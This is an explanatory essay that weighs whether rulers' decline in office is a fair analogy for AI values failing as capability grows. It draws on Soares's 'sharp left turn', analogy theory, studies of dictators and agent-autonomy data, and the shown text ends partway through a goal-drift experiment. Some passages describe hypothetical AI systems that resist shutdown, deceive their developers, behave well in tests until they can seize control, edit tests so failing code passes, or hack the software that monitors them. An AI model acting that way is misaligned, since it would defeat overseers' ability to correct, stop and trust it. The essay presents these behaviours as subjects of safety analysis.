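# Whether rulers' drift in office is a good analogy for AI values under growing capability

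## The claim about AI and the comparison with rulers

People have long complained that rulers behave worse the longer and more securely they hold power. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a similar pattern from AI systems. An AI system may treat people well while they can correct it or switch it off, and treat them badly once it is strong enough that they no longer can.

### Capability, alignment and generalization

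Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone writes out. Developers start with numbers that produce nonsense, set the network a task, score the result and adjust the numbers in the direction that would have scored better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. For a chatbot, early training is mostly predicting the next word in existing text. Later training rewards answers that human raters prefer, or solutions that a computer can check.

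*Capability* means what an AI system can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. *Alignment* means the degree to which the system pursues what its makers or users intend. Suppose a user asks a programming assistant to repair a program that fails its tests. If the assistant tries and fails, it lacks capability. If it could have repaired the program but instead edits the tests so that the broken program passes, it falls short in alignment.

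A trait *generalizes* when it carries over from training to new situations. Capability clearly generalizes to some degree, since an assistant that practised on programming exercises can usually work on a company's private code. Alignment may or may not generalize. For example, rewarding an assistant for admitting its mistakes during exercises could produce one that admits them everywhere, or one that admits them only where doing so earns a good score.

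Developers cannot settle by advance testing whether an AI system would behave well if it became much more powerful. They train and test it while they can still read its output, undo its actions and shut it down. Training can only imitate a situation in which the system could prevent all of that, so any good conduct there would have to carry over from when it was less powerful.

### The thesis and the argument for it

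The thesis is that capabilities generalize further than alignment, so that an AI system becomes competent in new situations where it no longer behaves well. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gave the best-known statement of this thesis in June 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had published it in nearly the same words earlier that month.

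Soares expects that some team will eventually build a system whose abilities extend far beyond its training, into fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system would probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He calls this jump in ability the "sharp left turn", and writes that the system's alignment will be "revealed to be shallow" at the same time.

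He compares good reasoning to the one deep basin in a landscape, where a ball released almost anywhere rolls to the same bottom. He calls this an "attractor well". A system that learns to play games and one that learns to write software both improve by forming accurate beliefs and planning ahead, because the same logic and physical world lie behind both tasks. Many kinds of training therefore push toward a single way of thinking.

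Soares describes a system's goal as a free parameter, a setting that the basin leaves open, because a good planner can plan for one goal as well as another. Nothing as strong as the pull of logic and physics draws the system's goals toward those its makers intended.

Soares expects growing competence to damage alignment rather than leave it unchanged, so a well-behaved weak system may not become a well-behaved strong one. Survival, resources and power help with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. He argues that a system that reasons well will therefore find reasons to resist shutdown and restraint, whatever its ultimate goal. He compares the training that taught it to accept shutdown to an old mistake in arithmetic, which does not last long once someone learns to calculate properly.

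He tells the story through an invented company, OpenMind, whose staff train systems in video games and simulations. For a long time the systems pursue objectives that the staff describe in plain English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, which is practice for accepting shutdown, and they refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, which is practice for doing no needless damage. They answer moral dilemmas as accurately as any other questions. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Earlier training had taught it not to persuade itself that bad situations were unlikely. That training holds, which fits the picture of the basin, since wishful thinking leads to poor plans. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the staff where that is useful.

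Soares takes his main analogy from evolution, and rulers appear nowhere in this argument. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes through their own children and other relatives. It did this by giving them hunger and sexual desire, which led to survival and offspring in their environment, rather than a wish to pass on genes. Humans later became clever enough to understand genetic fitness and pursue it deliberately, but they showed no interest in doing so. They invented condoms and kept eating good food because they liked it. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to the training process, genetic fitness to what the makers intended, and hunger and desire to the goals that training actually produced. Nobody could have seen the difference between the intended and actual goals by watching apes, because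 apes' appetites mostly served their genetic fitness.

Soares also considers it beside the point that language models can learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he argues it does not follow that a smarter chimpanzee would be more willing to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. He expects systems to keep improving on various measures of alignment before the turn. He concedes that this is an inconvenient feature of his view, because people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without the turn. He thinks the problem can be solved and compares solving it to mastering any other scientific field. His prediction covers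 what happens by default, if nobody finds a technical solution.

A more recent version of the case relies less on a sudden leap and more on the ordinary messiness of training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, starts from the fact that developers never know exactly what their training rewards. Labels contain errors, software contains bugs, and networks find strategies that no one considered. Networks become more capable despite such accidents. If engineers mean to train a network on weather data and load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the network may still end up knowing more than it did before. Even learning to cheat a checking program can require a network to become cleverer.

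Alignment tolerates much less error. If raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training will produce an agreeable system. Real concern for people might even lower a system's score, if it led the system to spend effort asking whether solving ten million calculus problems in a row was the best use of its time. Training would then favour a system that had stranger goals but stayed focused on the problems.

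After training, a system is also more likely to correct its mistaken beliefs than its unwanted goals. Suppose flawed data has taught a system to expect the answer to any logarithm problem to start with the digit 2. Eventually this habit will spoil a calculation, perhaps in a model of a suspension bridge in a storm, and a system that needs the right answer will trace the error and drop the habit. Now suppose flawed ratings have given a system a wish to seem nice, mixed with a wish to make people dependent on it. The second wish doesn't produce wrong answers that would expose it. The system may notice this wish and even decide to change it, but it will judge it by the goals it already has, which may not resemble what its trainers wanted. The essay finds the same asymmetry in humans. A student sitting a mathematics exam tries to calm the rush of adrenaline that once helped people escape from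 tigers, because it spoils the result, but feels no need to correct a sexual desire that contraception has separated from reproduction.

The essay responds to the common intuition that a system which acts well in training will keep acting well for the same reasons that a clever system stays clever. Some writers go further and hold that alignment generalizes more readily than capability.

### Acton's maxim and drift in office

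The political half of the comparison has a famous motto, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote it on 5 April 1887 in a letter to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman and historian (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*). Acton had written a critical review of Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal Creighton edited. Creighton printed the review but objected in private, and Acton replied with this letter (*Power and corruption*, First Things magazine).

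Their quarrel was about how historians should judge the dead. Acton thought Creighton had been far too gentle with the medieval popes who built up the Inquisition, and he rejected the principle that historians should presume popes and kings to have done no wrong. He argued that if historians presume anything, they should presume the opposite, and more strongly the greater the power, because they have to hold to account people whom the law could not. The maxim comes in his next sentence. He did not blame office alone, adding that great men are "almost always bad men" even when they have only influence, and that authority makes matters worse.

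Acton's maxim is about how much power people hold, and his examples are single crimes. He had heard that Elizabeth I asked a jailer to murder Mary Stuart and that William III ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. The comparison with AI needs a claim about change over time. *Drift in office* means that a ruler's conduct gets worse during their time in power, whatever the cause.

Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines is a well-documented case. He won the presidency in a competitive election in 1965 and again in 1969, and the constitution barred him from running for a third term. In September 1972, with little more than a year left in his term, he declared martial law. He shut down Congress and most of the press and jailed his opponents, among them Benigno Aquino, a senator whom many Filipinos expected to be the next president. A new constitution in 1973 allowed him to stay in office. He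 remained in power until February 1986, when mass protests after a fraudulent election drove him into exile. In 2003 the Philippine Supreme Court ordered the forfeiture of more than 650 million dollars in Swiss deposits, far more than his lawful income.

In this comparison, worse conduct means repressing opponents and the public, using office to grow rich, and refusing to leave when the rules require it, as Marcos did. Poor judgement and unpopular policies do not count, because the comparison is about how people with power treat those without it, and a ruler can govern badly without becoming less honest or humane.

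The definition leaves the cause open because a career like Marcos's fits more than one explanation. He and his wife opened Swiss accounts under false names in 1968, during his first term. A biographer could say that power corrupted him, or that he had been looking for his chance from the beginning and found more opportunities as the years passed.

Time in office also differs from *secure power*, which is power held with little risk of removal or punishment. The two often grow together, because a ruler whom nobody can remove tends to stay, but either can occur without the other. Helmut Kohl faced the voters throughout his sixteen years as chancellor of West Germany and then of the reunited country. A general who seizes power and arrests every rival may be secure within weeks.

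### How writers on AI use the comparison

Some people treat drift in office as evidence for the thesis. They reason that if good conduct gives way as people gain power, it will probably give way in other minds too. Others use rulers only to illustrate why tests on a weak system mislead. This problem is sometimes named after King Lear, whose elder daughters flattered him until he had handed over his kingdom. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky instead treated the corruption of human rulers as a reason to trust a well-designed AI more than a person. He wrote that such a machine would no more develop the human weakness for power by itself than its transistors would start to bleed.

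## The argument in steps, and what the comparison must share

The argument from rulers to AI has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Rulers' conduct gets worse as their power grows and becomes secure.
2. This happens because their earlier good conduct did not carry over to the new situation.
3. Growing capability puts an AI system in a relevantly similar situation.
4. The cause at work in rulers, or one like it, is also present in AI systems.
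5. So the conduct of AI systems will get worse too as their capability grows.

Historians can check whether rulers get worse by comparing their behavior early and late in their careers. It is harder to tell whether the rulers' goals changed or only their opportunities. Someone could accept all the claims about rulers and still reject the conclusion about AI. That conclusion also requires that growing capability affect an AI system roughly as growing power affects a ruler, and that the system contain something for the change to act on.

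Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only probable. For example, developers might keep correcting an AI system and so counteract whatever spoils rulers. The conclusion also covers only half of the thesis, because the history of rulers is evidence about conduct, not competence. Researchers can study competence directly by giving AI systems unfamiliar tasks.

### What makes an analogy good

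Much of the vocabulary for judging such comparisons comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which asks whether humans live on the moon. Known similarities between Earth and the moon, such as their spherical shape, make up the *positive analogy*. Known differences, such as the moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features that the familiar thing has and the other may or may not have, such as human inhabitants. An argument by analogy gives a reason to expect that the two things share one of these open features.

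The positive analogy between rulers and AI includes the fact that a new ruler and a new AI system have both acted mostly where other people could correct them. The negative analogy includes their origins, since evolution and upbringing shaped the ruler while training on text and tasks shaped the AI system. Worse conduct under growing power belongs to the neutral analogy, because people have seen it in rulers but don't yet know whether to expect it in AI.

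Counting similarities is a poor way to judge the comparison between rulers and AI systems. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, they have a 90% chance of agreeing in any further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two faults in this method. Nobody has a principled way to decide what counts as one property, and the person making the argument chooses which properties to list. A supporter of the comparison could mention that rulers and AI systems both give advice, handle secrets and deal with millions of people. A critic could reply that AI systems have no children, childhood or need for sleep. Neither list helps predict whether an AI's values will change as it becomes more capable.

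A similarity can even weaken an argument, so counting similarities can mislead. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today. The cold Mars of today is more like Antarctica, but ancient Mars was more likely to have life, because cold makes life harder.

Hesse required a causal link, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the predicted feature. There must also be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of link could exist in the other case, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that link. The comparison between Earth and the moon fails this last test because humans need air and the moon has none, however many other similarities there are.

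When two cases share the relevant cause, their other differences matter little. Beta-blockers, for example, change the heart rate of dogs and other animals by blocking the receptors on which adrenaline acts. Adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so researchers had good reason to expect that beta-blockers would affect it too. The prediction depends only on the receptors, so the many other differences between dogs and people don't weaken it.

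Bartha later built an account of analogy around the same idea. He asks for a clear connection in the familiar case between the known similarities and the predicted one, and for some reason to think the connection could also hold in the new case. As Kenny Easwaran explains in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, this divides the features of the two things into critical and secondary ones. An argument makes its conclusion plausible if the two things share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ in another. Secondary features only make the argument somewhat stronger or weaker.

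The explanation determines which features are critical. Mars has two moons, both too small to raise tides. This is a serious objection to the idea of life on Mars if life on Earth began in tide pools, but hardly matters if it began somewhere else.

Whether a difference between rulers and AI systems matters also depends on why rulers get worse. If the main reason is that their health and judgement fail with age, the argument fails, because software does not age. If many rulers behave well only while others can punish them, ageing is irrelevant, and an AI system could well be in the same position. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4, the claim of a common cause. Candidates for that cause include drives that evolution gave to humans, habits that AI systems may absorb from human writing, and fear of rivals. Writers also disagree about whether power makes people worse. *Extreme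 concentration of power over ASI*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), defends the view that people tend to become better under good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances of all.

An analogy can lead to a correct prediction even when no one knows the cause behind it. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning as well and asked for an experiment to settle the matter. He was right, although he had observed a strong correlation and knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth.

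Rulers are a weaker basis for an analogy than Franklin had. They are all human, so even if every ruler had become worse in office, we could not tell whether this happens to powerful agents in general or only to powerful people. Nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, which would be to give an AI system a real chance to take control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this inability to test safely the most central challenge in giving AI systems safe motives, because a bad result might leave nobody able to try again.

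### Skill, authority and freedom from being stopped

According to premise 3, growing capability puts an AI system in a situation like that of a ruler gaining power. This comparison is difficult because "power" can mean skill, authority or freedom from being stopped, and an agent can gain one without the others.

*Skill* is what an agent can accomplish on its own. *Authority* is the standing to have other people or machines carry out its decisions. *Freedom from being stopped* means that nobody can prevent its actions, undo them or punish it for them. A good safecracker has skill but no authority. A traffic officer has authority, but superiors and courts can overrule him. A child who inherits an absolute throne may have great authority before acquiring any skill.

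Office gives a ruler authority and sometimes freedom from being stopped, but it does not add skill. Marcos was no cleverer the day after he declared martial law than the day before, though far fewer people could stop him. Rulers do learn on the job, and after ten years a president may know exactly which generals he can trust, but he learns this through ordinary practice and still has a human mind.

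Soares's thesis is about a very large change in skill, to the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He adds that a system could make this jump without rewriting itself, since humans surpassed other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds.

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI system that keeps the same capabilities but gets new options from one whose capabilities change. He compares the first to an extremely nice and honest person who gets the chance to kill someone and steal their money. The second is like the same person taking a new drug that raises intelligence, and then getting the same chance. Carlsmith thinks an increase in capability would probably alter an AI system's psychology more deeply and less predictably than a new opportunity, which mainly tests the psychology it already has.

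Taking office is much more like getting an opportunity to steal than like taking the drug. Records of rulers can therefore help show what happens when an agent with fixed abilities meets new temptations. They provide very little evidence about what happens to an agent's motives when its mind becomes much more powerful, because no ruler has gone through that. If rulers do get worse, an AI system that gained both new temptations and new abilities might do worse still, or its new abilities might help it see more clearly why it should behave well. We cannot tell from history which would happen.

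Premise 3 can still survive in a narrower form, because skill can make a system harder to stop. A system good enough at hacking can escape from computers that would have held a weaker one, and a system good enough at manipulation may be dangerous just to talk to. Carlsmith points out that as capability grows, dangerous options turn up in more ordinary settings, leaving fewer settings in which developers can test the system safely. So growing skill may put an AI system in something like a ruler's position even if nobody appoints it.

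Carlsmith advises developers to keep the two kinds of change apart by raising a system's capabilities only where it has no dangerous options, testing it thoroughly there, and giving it new options afterwards. If they managed this, each step to greater power would look more like taking office, and the record of rulers would become more relevant. He concedes that the two changes may sometimes have to happen together. He also says researchers could study the corrupting effect of power in a safe setting, but suspects that a safe version would leave out something that matters. The same uncertainty would apply to a person whom others planned to make all-powerful or much more intelligent, so part of the difficulty is not specific to AI.

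The King Lear problem is the closest counterpart to accession that writers on AI have described. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, explains one way it could arise. An AI with an ambitious aim, or one that only wanted to avoid shutdown, could work out that its best course was to behave well in every test until it had a chance to take control.

The essay classes this as a case of distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and the ones it now meets. This shift is especially awkward because the difference is the system's own new power. In a mechanical example, Volkswagen programmed some of its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars gave off up to forty times as much nitrogen oxide as they did in the laboratory. Tests on real roads can expose a car like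 that, but AI systems have no safe equivalent of a road test.

Karnofsky treats growth in ability as a separate problem. He compares studying today's systems to learn about more human-like ones to studying human medicine with only laboratory mice, and predicting systems far beyond human ability to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. The analogy with rulers fits the King Lear problem well but is much less useful for systems whose abilities have changed.

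### Which developments in AI resemble accession to office

Some changes in how people use AI are quite close to a promotion. Many companies now use AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or sending messages. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. Acting without sign-off can mean anything from sorting email to moving money, so the 70% figure does not measure how much authority the agents have. The 49% figure comes closer to measuring how free they are from being stopped, since people can hardly undo or punish actions they never find out about.

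Anthropic has studied how long people let its programming agent, Claude Code, work by itself. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the study covered millions of interactions, and CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* also gives the main findings. Among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

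The increase was smooth across releases of new models. If greater skill fully explained it, the time would probably have jumped with each more capable model. Anthropic concluded that existing models could already work more independently than they do. So part of the change comes from people letting the agent do more, which makes it a fairly good match for a ruler's gain in authority.

But the same study also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, though they approve fewer single steps in advance. They seem to have exchanged one form of supervision for another, relying less on approval in advance and more on stepping in when something looks wrong. This makes the agent's position more like that of a mayor who could lose the next election than that of a dictator whose power is secure.

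The table sorts four developments by what the AI system gains.

| Development | Skill | Authority | Freedom from being stopped | Like accession to office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model solves harder mathematics problems and has the same permissions as the old one | Grows | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |
| A company lets its existing model make payments without a manager's approval | Unchanged | Grows | Grows | Yes |
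| Users stop approving each step but still interrupt | Unchanged | Grows a little | Grows a little | Partly |
| A new model becomes good enough at hacking to disable the software that monitors it | Grows | Unchanged | Grows | Partly, though it resembles a coup more than an appointment |

Most headlines about AI progress are about the kind of change in the first row. In practice, the changes often happen together, because people give wider permissions to systems that have become more skilled. If a company's agent behaves worse after such an upgrade, the company will have trouble telling whether the new abilities or the new permissions were responsible.

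In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate over the thesis, Steven Byrnes considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capability. He reconciles the two partly by noting that their supporters assume different levels of AI autonomy and human supervision. If people keep supervising AI systems closely as the systems become more skilled, the systems will not be in a ruler's position.

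### One ruler and many systems

Drift in office happens to one person, often over decades. The Marcos who fled in 1986 was the same man who won the 1965 election, with the same memories, family and enemies. AI systems rarely last that long. Developers replace them, often within a year, with new models that may have been trained quite differently.

A new model that behaves worse than the old one resembles a bad king who succeeds a good one, and is not necessarily a case of drift. The cause may lie in how the developers trained the new model, which they can change before they train the next. A better counterpart to drift would be a single system whose conduct worsened during a long period of use, or whose motives changed partway through training as it became more capable.

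Carlsmith thinks that people have worried too much about one AI system having to keep its original motives as it goes from human ability to something vastly greater. He expects a series of generations instead. Each would need to behave well only at its own level of ability, and could then help people prepare the next one. For rulers, this would be like a country in which every leader serves a short term and helps choose and train a successor.

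This difference weakens the comparison with rulers more than it weakens the thesis. Soares's prediction does not require a system to have been in use for a long time. A newly trained system could have motives that worked well enough at the lower levels of ability it passed through in training, but failed once it became capable enough. Training a replacement would not help if the same method produced the same flaw each time. The replacement might also be harder to judge, because repeatedly training against methods of detecting deception may produce a system that hides it better.

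### An example with invented numbers

A calculation helps show what determines how much the history of rulers should change someone's mind about AI. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose someone gives the thesis a 30% chance of being true before considering rulers. Leaving rulers out of that figure is hard, because almost everyone has heard that power corrupts. Anyone whose 30% already reflects that knowledge would count it twice by raising the figure after considering rulers. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as one reason to doubt that analogies can confirm a hypothesis in the usual way.

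The person next estimates that rulers would drift with a probability of 90% if the thesis were true and 85% if it were false. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the thesis is true in 300, and rulers drift in 270 of those. It is false in the other 700, and rulers drift in 595 of those. If rulers drift in our world, it is one of the 865 worlds where they do. The thesis is true in 270 of those 865, or about 31%, so the history of bad rulers has raised this person's confidence in the thesis by only about one percentage point, from 30%.

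If the second estimate were 45% instead, rulers would drift in only 315 of the 700 worlds where the thesis is false. Rulers would drift in 585 worlds in total, and the thesis would be true in 270 of them, or about 46%. Someone who could not decide between the two estimates might use 65%, halfway between them, which would give a probability of about 37% that the thesis is true.

The result depends on the ratio between the two estimates, not on how common drift is. If rulers had a 20% chance of drifting when the thesis was true and a 10% chance when it was false, finding drift would still raise the credence to 46%, even though drift would be fairly rare. More examples of corrupt rulers therefore add little to the argument, because they can make people surer that rulers drift but do not show that rulers would have behaved better if the thesis were false.

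The choice between 85% and 45% depends on why rulers drift. If old age, an inherited hunger for status or fear of being overthrown is enough to explain it, rulers would go bad however well alignment generalized in AI, and a figure near 85% is reasonable. A figure near 45% fits the belief that good conduct learned under supervision tends to break down in any mind that escapes supervision. Rulers and AI systems would then share a weakness, and without it most rulers would have stayed about as decent as when they took office.

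## Whether rulers get worse with time, and how much is ageing

Premise 1 of the argument is that rulers' conduct gets worse as their power grows and becomes secure. A proper test would measure the same rulers early and late in their careers, and include obscure and decent rulers as well as famous villains. Reliable yearly figures for theft or cruelty are scarce, partly because the people responsible control the records. Economists have had more success with national income, which most countries estimate every year.

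### Growth and years in office

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, followed 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. For each year, they compared how long the current ruler had held office with the growth of income per person, controlling for other influences such as investment, schooling and how rich the country was at the start. Each extra year in office was associated with growth about 0.13 percentage points lower. After twenty years, the difference is about 2.6 points, in a sample where growth averaged 1.6% a year.

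Inflation also rose with years in office, and democratic institutions weakened. The institutional decline comes closest to a measure of a ruler's conduct, because closing parliament or cancelling elections lowers a country's democracy score.

The paper did not find the effect on growth in oil-producing countries or in countries with a long history as states, a group in which it included Egypt and Ethiopia. If long rule made rulers worse regardless of their surroundings, growth should have suffered in old states too, unless their institutions protected the economy from a ruler who had got worse.

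Slow growth is a poor measure of drift in office because bad judgement alone can cause it. Papaioannou and van Zanden give one explanation of this kind. Ministers who fear a dictator tell him what he wants to hear. He knows this, trusts nobody, and ends up making policy on false information. The published version of their paper, *The dictator effect* (2014), combines this explanation with a change in the dictator's personality, which they call the "winner effect". The growth figures fit either explanation equally well.

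Growth can also affect who stays in power, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the state of the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. According to an article of the same title in Kellogg Insight, from Northwestern University's business school, the data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 65 died in office from natural causes and 12 in accidents.

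Jones and Olken (2005) found that leaders affect growth, most strongly in autocracies. Their 2004 paper, *Do Leaders Matter?*, also reported that growth seemed to improve after an autocrat died, but the 2005 abstract omits this claim. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank study, describes the effect they found as positive in some cases and negative in others. If autocrats reliably ran their countries down, growth should usually recover after they die, so a mixed result is mild evidence against that idea. The test is indirect, though, because it compares a ruler's last years with his successor's first years, not with his own early years.

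Some political scientists expect leaders to get worse with time even in democracies. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita analyse how leaders divide spending between public goods, which benefit everyone, and private rewards for the supporters who keep them in power. In their analysis, among both democratic leaders and autocrats who need the same number of supporters, those who have served longer provide fewer public goods and shift the balance toward private rewards. But the number of supporters a leader needs matters more than time served, and democratic leaders still provide more public goods than autocrats do.

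### Who seeks office, who keeps it and who becomes famous

Bad results late in long reigns do not show that individual rulers got worse, because worse rulers may have stayed longer. Suppose one ruler brings 3% growth a year and leaves after four years, while his successor brings 1% a year for twenty years. Average growth falls from 2% in the first four years in office to 1% in later years, though neither ruler got worse. Papaioannou and van Zanden controlled for lasting differences between countries but not between individual rulers, so their estimate may include some of this effect.

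For that to happen, worse rulers would have to last longer, and there are reasons to think some do. A ruler may stay in power because he jails his opponents, for example. *Tenure through Tyranny?* (Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood, 2022) treats the length of a leader's rule as an outcome of the struggle between governments and dissidents, using cases from Africa and Latin America between 1990 and 2006. Bad conduct can therefore be a cause of long tenure as well as a result of it.

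Economic failure has the opposite effect. *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, a review of the same debate, cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Incompetent rulers therefore tend to leave early, which should make long-serving ones look better on average. Papaioannou and van Zanden found a decline despite this, which makes their finding harder to dismiss.

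People who want power badly enough to fight for it may be more ruthless than average before they get it, and may hide this until hiding it stops being useful. Marcos had secret Swiss accounts four years before he declared martial law in 1972. A biographer who started that year would miss the earlier signs and see a good president turning bad.

Relying on famous rulers distorts the picture further. Papaioannou and van Zanden open with the presidents whom protesters tried to bring down in the Arab Spring, and illustrate their argument with Mugabe, Mobutu, Gaddafi and Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast. These four are not a random sample. We can't see how another twenty years in power would have changed rulers who left early, such as George Washington, and few people outside Botswana could name the presidents who governed it quietly and retired.

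The evidence supports a weaker form of Premise 1 than the one usually stated. Long rule is associated with worse results in autocracies with weak institutions. Careers like Mugabe's clearly show that some rulers get worse, but no study described here shows that the typical ruler does.

### A ruler who improved

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, is the usual counterexample to the claim that rulers get worse with time. In 43 BC, while still called Octavian, he joined Mark Antony and Lepidus in publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The historian Appian put the number condemned at about 300 senators and 2,000 men from the wealthy class below them. Octavian defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC, and by the following year no rival had an army to match his. He took the name Augustus in 27 BC and ruled until his death in AD 14. He never published such lists again, and former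 enemies held high office under him.

Historians accept the outline because both hostile and friendly ancient writers describe it. They are more cautious about the mildness. Augustus himself wrote the best-known account of his achievements, in which he claims to have spared all citizens who asked for pardon. The fullest surviving narratives date from a century or more after his death. He continued to execute or exile people accused of plotting against him, and Tacitus reports critics who called his peace bloody.

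Not all writers agree that Augustus's character improved. Seneca, advising the young Nero, conceded that Augustus was merciful in old age but refused to call worn-out cruelty mercy. Ronald Syme's *The Roman Revolution* (1939) portrayed him as a faction leader who changed his methods after winning. There is good evidence that Augustus killed far fewer people once he was secure, but the evidence on whether he became kinder is poor.

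Jerry Rawlings of Ghana is a modern case. He took power by force in 1979 and again at the end of 1981, and both takeovers led to killings. He later won two multiparty elections and left office in 2001, when the constitution required it. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2014) compared him with Mugabe, who became more repressive, and built a mathematical model in which the same kind of person could end up like either man. In the model, the more wrongs a dictator has already committed, the more he gains from further repression, so a dictator with few crimes behind him can settle into moderation.

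Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2016), in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, added that a dictator does not know in advance how much he can get away with. He finds out by trying, and may accidentally go too far and regret it, so stronger accountability could benefit him as well as the public. This is a theory of how rulers' careers could diverge, not a count of how many do, but it gives a reason to doubt that time affects all rulers the same way.

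### Separating age from time in office

A ruler grows a year older with every year in office, so nobody can separate the effects of ageing from those of time in office by looking at a single career. The comparison with AI depends on separating them, because software does not age.

Age could change how a ruler governs even if he stays healthy. The economist Mancur Olson compared dictators to bandits. One who expects to stay for decades has a reason to let the country prosper, since he can tax it every year, while one who expects to leave soon gains more by plundering it. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that a dictator's time horizon shrinks as his reign goes on, so he gradually shifts from the first kind to the second.

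Comparing rulers who took power at different ages helps a little to separate ageing from time in office. Gaddafi was 27 when he seized power in Libya in 1969, and Mugabe was 56 when he became prime minister of Zimbabwe in 1980. Income per person fell steeply under both after a better start. Libya's long slide began in the 1980s, when Gaddafi was about 40, too young to be senile or to be thinking about his last years in office. This suggests that ageing isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that time in office was to blame, because falling oil prices could explain much of the slide, as high prices probably explain the earlier gains.

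David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and Jonathan Davidson, an American psychiatrist, blamed office more directly. In *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), a study of American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years, they proposed a medical syndrome with fourteen symptoms. Half of these overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, but they considered five unique to hubris syndrome, including identifying oneself with the nation, using the royal "we" and feeling certain of vindication by history or God.

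A diagnosis requires at least three of the fourteen symptoms, including at least one of the five, and no other mental illness that could explain them. Owen and Davidson diagnosed it in David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. They wrote that leaders acquire the syndrome, usually after years of success with few constraints, and they expected it to fade after the leaders left office. If they are right, power causes the syndrome and age has little to do with it.

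The evidence for this is thin. Owen and Davidson diagnosed their subjects from biographies and public behaviour, and no independent raters assessed the same leaders without knowing who they were. Owen had led a party that opposed Thatcher and had already published a book on hubris with Bush and Blair in its subtitle, so the leaders who prompted the idea were also used as evidence for it. Politicians may also be arrogant before they win office, and the public may see more of it afterwards because office brings more media coverage. The full title of the 2009 paper puts a question mark after "an acquired personality disorder".

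Many of the symptoms also concern judgement and self-regard, which are not closely related to the conduct in premise 1. Owen and Davidson say Thatcher had the syndrome, but she still left office in 1990 when she didn't have enough support from her own party.

### What corresponds to ageing in an AI system

A trained model does not wear out with use or age, because its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same until a developer changes them. The analogy therefore fails for bodily ageing, and whatever share of rulers' decline comes from failing health gives no reason to worry about AI.

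The text a model works from does change over a long period of use. At each step, an AI agent reads a record of its instructions, its past actions and their results, and uses it to choose its next action. The record can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word. An agent can therefore behave differently on its thousandth step than on its first, even if its parameters are fixed. Unlike a ruler, an agent can be restarted as a fresh copy with an empty record.

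Researchers use *goal drift* to mean a change over time in the goals an AI system acts on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having four models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. They instructed each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news articles and emails that encouraged the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

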